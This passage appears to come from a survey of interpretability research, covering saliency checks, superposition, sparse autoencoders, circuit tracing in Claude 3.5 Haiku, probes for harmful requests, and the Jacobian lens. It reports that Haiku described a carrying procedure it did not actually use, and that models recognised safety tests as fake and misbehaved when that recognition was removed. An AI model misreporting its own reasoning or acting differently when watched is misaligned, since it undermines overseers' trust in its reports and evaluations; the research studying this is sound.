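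Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of pictures had biased the test. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so even a random network's map may highlight the digit, as a trained network's map should. The two maps would then look alike even if the method worked correctly.

They made new tasks in which the relevant part of the image was known and an untrained network had no reason to favour it. In one task, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backprop's maps highlighted only the espresso in the trained network, but both photographs in an untrained one. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks.

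This shows that Guided Backprop can depend on what a network has learned. The problem remains for ordinary photographs, where people mostly used the method and where its maps barely changed when the learning was removed. Yona and Greenfeld accepted that a map should depend on the network, but they concluded more broadly that the test is too weak to rank methods. That seems right, since a map of random dots calculated from the weights would pass the test by changing completely whenever the weights did.

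### How researchers judge these methods now

Activation maximisation is still in use. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) uses gradient ascent much as Erhan and colleagues did. The main complaint is about the pictures current methods produce, which are often unrecognisable and full of repeated patterns (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, *VITAL*, 2025). Adding constraints can make the pictures more natural, but *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed constraints may introduce biases from outside the network. Using an image generator has a similar drawback, because it is hard to separate the generator's contribution from that of the network under study (*Sparks of Explainability*, 2025).

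The scrambling test has become routine for saliency maps. *AgroVisNet* (2026), on a plant disease classifier, and *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) both report that their Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform when the weights in the last layers were randomized. These results are reassuring but unsurprising, because Grad-CAM had already passed the test in 2018 and makes its map from a late layer.

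Both studies also measured whether the marked pixels affected the network's output. A deletion test removes pixels, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and an insertion test restores them in the same order. If the map is accurate, the network's confidence should fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second. The sign-language study compared Grad-CAM with a variant whose maps fitted tightly around the fingers. When the researchers kept only the region marked by the sharper maps, the network's confidence fell by 97.4 per cent on average. The network had been using the whole hand, so Grad-CAM's blurrier maps described its behaviour better.

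*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, notes that the results of these measurements depend on how large the removed pieces are, what replaces them, and whether one measures confidence in the network's answer or in the correct one. If a program blacks out parts of a leaf, for instance, the black squares may look like disease and change the network's confidence for a reason unrelated to the map.

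## Tracing computation inside language models, 2020 to 2026

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed working out, connection by connection, how a network gets from an image's pixels to its answer, which saliency maps and activation maximisation don't explain. Researchers would first find the network's features, the properties of the input that it represents, and then read the weights that compute one feature from others. Olah and colleagues called a set of features and the weights between them a circuit.

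Olah and colleagues' clearest example was a family of units in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Each unit seemed to respond to curves at a particular angle. The photographs that activated it most showed such curves, but earlier comparisons with random directions had shown that similar pictures are weak evidence of what a unit detects. The researchers therefore drew artificial curves and recorded which ones each unit responded to. They also rotated photographs and found that as one unit's activation fell, the next unit in the family became active.

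The researchers then examined the weights and found that the curve units take most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. Between an early curve detector and a later one for the same angle, the strong positive weights lie along the shape of the curve. To test this interpretation, they set all the weights by hand to match it, and the handmade units behaved much like the trained ones. A wrong description would probably fail that test, though the trained network also had many smaller weights that they could not explain.

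Other units were harder to interpret. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have nothing obvious in common. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had run into the same problem with NETtalk. Olah and colleagues suspected that networks fit in more features by spreading them over many units, and called this superposition.

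### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has only two units and has to store three features, A, B and C. The activations of two units are a point in a plane, so each feature can have its own direction in that plane, 120 degrees from the others:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer stores an input by adding up the directions of its active features. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the products. A feature of strength 1 gives a reading of 1 in its own direction and −0.5 in each of the other two. Most modern networks then apply a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

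| Active features | Activations | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The arrangement recovers a single active feature perfectly. When two features are active, it recovers each at half strength, and when three are active, they cancel out completely, so it works only if features are rarely active together.

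If each feature is on with probability p, independently of the others, the triangle's total squared error averages 1.5p² + 1.5p³, because the error is 0.5 when two features are on and 3 when all three are. The alternative, giving A and B a unit each and always guessing p for C, has an average error of p(1 − p). The triangle has the lower average error whenever p is below one third. At p = 0.05, its error is about a twelfth of the alternative's.

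Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. They gave a network two dimensions for five features of different importance. It stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest when the features were often active. When they were rarely active, it stored more of them, with some overlap, and five equally important features formed a regular pentagon. A network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

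These experiments show that superposition can happen in networks whose features the experimenters invented and could therefore check. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the results would apply to real networks, where nobody has a list of the true features.

### Undoing the overlap

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover such a list. Researchers train it on the activations of one layer of the network they are studying. It has many more hidden units than that layer, and its task is to reproduce the layer's activations while using as few of them as possible. If x is the list of activations, a the list of hidden activations and D the table of directions, each of length 1, training looks for settings that minimise

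‖x − Da‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …).

The first term is the error in reproducing x. The second penalises hidden activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers then label each hidden unit by looking at the texts or pictures that activate it.

In the plane with three features, the penalty does not guarantee that the autoencoder will end up with the intended one hidden unit for each of A, B and C. The point (0.5, 0.87) means "A and B", and describing it with those two units incurs a penalty of 2λ. But the point lies at a distance of 1 from the centre, halfway between the directions of A and B, so a fourth hidden unit pointing that way could describe it alone for a penalty of λ. If A and B often occur together, training may favour the extra unit, and a researcher would then label a feature that the layer never stored separately.

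Larger autoencoders can also split one feature into several narrower ones, or leave exceptions in a general one. For example, a unit might respond to US cities except New York and Los Angeles because other units respond to those two.

### A replacement for part of Claude

Language models produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Their attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, alternate with MLP layers, which are ordinary layers of units that process the information at each position. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a way to trace how a feature in one layer leads to a feature in another.

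Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers from their inputs, again with only a few features active at a time. Replacing the MLP units with these features gives what they call a replacement model. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

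From this they draw an attribution graph for one particular text. Each active feature is a point, and the strength of an arrow from one feature to another is

activation of the first feature × weight between the two.

A feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to the next feature contributes 1 to it. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, much as the voltages did at a response unit of the Mark I. The researchers keep the attention patterns fixed at their values in the original model and add "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. A graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes about nine tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. People then group the remaining features by hand.

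### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues used the sum 36 + 59 as one of their test cases. Two-digit addition has only 10,000 possible problems, from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, so they could plot every feature's activation on all of them and know exactly what each feature responded to on this task. This was necessary because they had made numerous mistakes when labelling the same features from ordinary texts.

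*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of Haiku, includes a graph of how the model adds 36 and 59. The graph shows the model working on the size of the answer and its last digit in parallel. Two of the three main paths deal with size, at different levels of precision. On these paths, a feature for a number near 36 plus a number near 60 feeds another for "the sum is near 92". On the third path, a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 feeds one for "the sum ends in 5".

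The estimate of 92 and the final digit 5 are enough to determine the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The model never has to carry a 1 from the ones to the tens. The estimate can be off by almost 5 and still lead to the right answer, but an estimate of 89 would have given 85.

The step in the middle, where a feature recognises the combination of 6 and 9, is there for a reason that Minsky and Papert would have recognised. No single unit that adds up separate signals from the two numbers can detect "the sum is 5". Suppose it comes on for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Let p be the signal for the first number and q the signal for the second:

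p(1) + q(4) > θ and p(2) + q(3) > θ

Adding the two and regrouping gives

[p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)] > 2θ,

so the unit must also come on for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, and both are wrong. This is the argument against computing exclusive-or with one unit. The model gets around it with a layer of features that each recognise one kind of pair, such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8, and a later feature that comes on for any pair whose sum ends in 5.

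### Testing the paths

The graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph on Haiku itself. They set a group of features to the negative of their normal values, a stronger disturbance than ablation, which would set them to zero.

| Features reversed | Effect |
|---|---|
| "ends in 6" | last-digit path suppressed, size mostly unaffected; the model answers 98 |
| "ends in 9" | the same path suppressed; the model answers 91 |
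| the rough sizes of the two numbers | size path suppressed, last digit unaffected |
| "6 plus 9" | the answers spread over a range of 5 |
| "the sum ends in 95" | the answers spread more widely |

The experiments support the separation between size and last digit much better than they support any exact account of how the model combines them. When the 6 was removed and the model answered 98, it might have added 9 to itself, got 18 and kept the 8. By the same reasoning, removing the 9 should have left 6 + 6 and an answer of 92, but the model gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise taking such numerology "with a grain of salt".

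Lindsey and colleagues found better evidence in texts with no visible sum. The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in a list of scientific references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the model had to add 36 to 1959 to get 1995, and the last digits of those two numbers are again 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998, as their description implied.

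They also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before and showed no such procedure. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training texts, but learned to add through backpropagation, which rewards a right answer however the model reaches it.

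This is good evidence that the model's explanation leaves out the main method the model uses. It is weaker evidence that the model never carries a 1, because the transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent, and a graph can't show what the transcoder missed.

### Where the method fails

Addition is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases a biased sample. Even in the published cases, they think they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

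Attention causes many of the failures. When Claude had to choose between 1776, 1945 and 1865 as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option. The graph did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. In another test, the model refused a request for malicious software that was disguised with scrambled spelling. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

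The labels also make features look tidier than they are. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", expecting to find a feature for saying that word, but no feature was active on all twelve. When a concept is split across features like this, they group features with related meanings, which is laborious and depends on their judgement.

The replacement model may not compute its answers the way Haiku does. Two units with different weights can both compute AND, and two large networks can likewise agree on every answer while working differently. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token in only half of the test cases, though the researchers had excluded the easy ones. On any single prompt, error nodes correct the replacement's errors so that its output matches the original's exactly, which means the match isn't evidence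 that the two models work the same way.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a case where the structure of a cross-layer transcoder may differ from that of the model it is meant to explain. For the puzzle "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to …", a layer-by-layer version of the method shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other through the network. The cross-layer transcoder compresses such chains into a few early features, which makes its graph easier to read but inaccurate if the model actually uses the chain.

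Researchers compared the replacement model with the original by making the same small changes in both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The differences grew with each further layer. In a separate test, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. The graphs are therefore useful for suggesting what to test, but less reliable for long chains of steps.

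Some of the tests are also easier to pass than they seem. The technique for changing features holds the earlier layers at preset values, so effects in those layers automatically agree with the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues rely mainly on changes in the model's output. Their most convincing result concerns the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California found in a sentence about Oakland, the model wrote "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised Dallas and Austin as a pair, it would have had no representation of Texas to swap. However, the graph also showed a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

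Each of these graphs explains one output for one text. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes the main obstacle to explaining more than that, which follows from superposition. Because feature directions overlap, a weight that connects two features also creates weaker connections to others. Some of these link features that never occur together, so they appear in the weights but have no effect on real texts. A graph for a single prompt avoids most of them by including only active features.

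### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders do anything useful that simpler methods don't. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. They compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations with weights learned from labelled examples. The probe is essentially a single ADALINE that takes its inputs from a language model's activations instead of toggle switches.

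Researchers trained a probe and classifiers using autoencoder features on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 3,850 of a different kind. The test examples included new "jailbreaks", which are phrases designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question. The probe was almost perfect on both the familiar and the unfamiliar examples. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 features did well on familiar examples but distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

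When the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, it too did worse on the unfamiliar examples. This suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information the task needed.

The features did help by revealing that the harmful and harmless requests came from collections with different formatting, such as a tendency to end in brackets, which a classifier could have used as a shortcut. The team corrected the data before comparing the methods, which may have helped the probe. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well. It also pointed out that earlier successful studies each examined a single example and varied in how rigorously they compared it with alternatives.

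Smith and colleagues gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they did not call them useless. They thought interpretability researchers had probably put too much effort into them, and they doubted that related methods, including transcoders, would transform the field soon. Their results undermine the hope that an autoencoder's features are the model's own concepts, since such features should have worked at least as well as the probe on new examples. The experiment does not refute the addition study. A probe can detect a harmful request without showing how the model processes it, and someone has to know what to look for before training one.

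*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, adds the more basic objection that sparse autoencoders divide up a network's activations, while researchers aim to understand the mechanisms that produce those activations.

### The case for urgency, and networks built to be read

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an April 2025 essay that understanding how AI models work was urgent. He called the lack of understanding of AI systems "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", a line quoted in *Tracing Thought in Language Models*. He described a race between understanding models and making them more powerful, and set Anthropic the goal of being able, by 2027, to reliably detect most problems in a model by looking inside it.

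Turing had expected in 1950 that people would not fully understand what happened inside learning machines, but by the 2020s people were using such machines much more. Amodei and Smith's team at DeepMind also disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. The team considered it very worthwhile to find out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims, and thought an imperfect understanding might be enough for that. Their doubts were about one family of tools, and the urgency of the research is a good reason to fund it but doesn't make any particular method more reliable.

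In 2020, Olah and colleagues had also suggested training networks so that units with several meanings never form. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried a similar approach. They forced most of the weights in small language models to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in a computer program with the same kind of mark that opened it, they could cut the model down to a small circuit that a person could follow. The circuit is part of the model that does the task, so no replacement model is needed. However, sparser weights made models of the same size less capable, and keeping larger models readable remained difficult. Gao and colleagues also reported preliminary results suggesting that researchers could adapt the method to explain models already trained in the ordinary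 way.

### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that looks for words instead of features. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It measures which words the activations in a middle layer would tend to make the model say, either immediately or later. If h is the list of activations at one position in the text, then, apart from a rescaling step,

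scores = U × J × h.

The table J records how much each number in the last layer changes, on average, when a number in h changes slightly. The researchers calculate J by averaging the results of backpropagation on 1,000 texts. U is the model's own table for turning the last layer into a score for every token.

The averaging separates a direction's general effect from effects specific to one context. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score of "insect" by 1 in every text, and the score of "yes" by 30 in just one text, which contains a question about insects. Over 1,000 texts, the average increases are 1 for "insect" and 0.03 for "yes", so the lens links that direction with "insect".

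When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the numbers. In the middle layers, the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done" as the count went on, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". For faulty code, the lens indicated that the model had detected the bug.

Readers can easily read too much into lists like these, because the lens ranks the whole vocabulary and so always produces some top words. The words make little sense in roughly the first third of the layers, so the method at least doesn't produce plausible lists everywhere. The experiments that changed the model are stronger evidence. When researchers suppressed these word-like representations, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

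Another experiment tested the prediction that if the model reasons with the same representations it would use to speak, changing what it would say should change what it does. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. After training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens, and removing the corresponding representations undid most of the improvement.

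Gurnee and colleagues conclude that language models have a small set of representations that they can report and reason with, and a much larger amount of processing that they cannot. They compare the smaller set to the "global workspace" in a theory of how some information in the brain becomes available for speech and deliberate thought. The parallel paths in the addition case would belong to the processing that the model cannot report, though the two studies looked at different models.

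The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop that theory, responded at Anthropic's invitation. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that the paper changed during their discussions with Anthropic, partly because of their questions. Their commentary is therefore closer to a review of the work while it was in progress than to an independent replication. *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model. It concludes that the results do not establish whether Claude has subjective experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question.

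Gurnee and colleagues see a more immediate use in safety testing. In some tests that tempted a model to misbehave, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test. Removing these representations sometimes led to malicious behaviour that had been absent before. In a model that other training had made prone to writing malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Such words give an auditor good reason to investigate further, but their absence is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The basic lens covers only concepts that the model can express in a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues believe that it captures even those incompletely.
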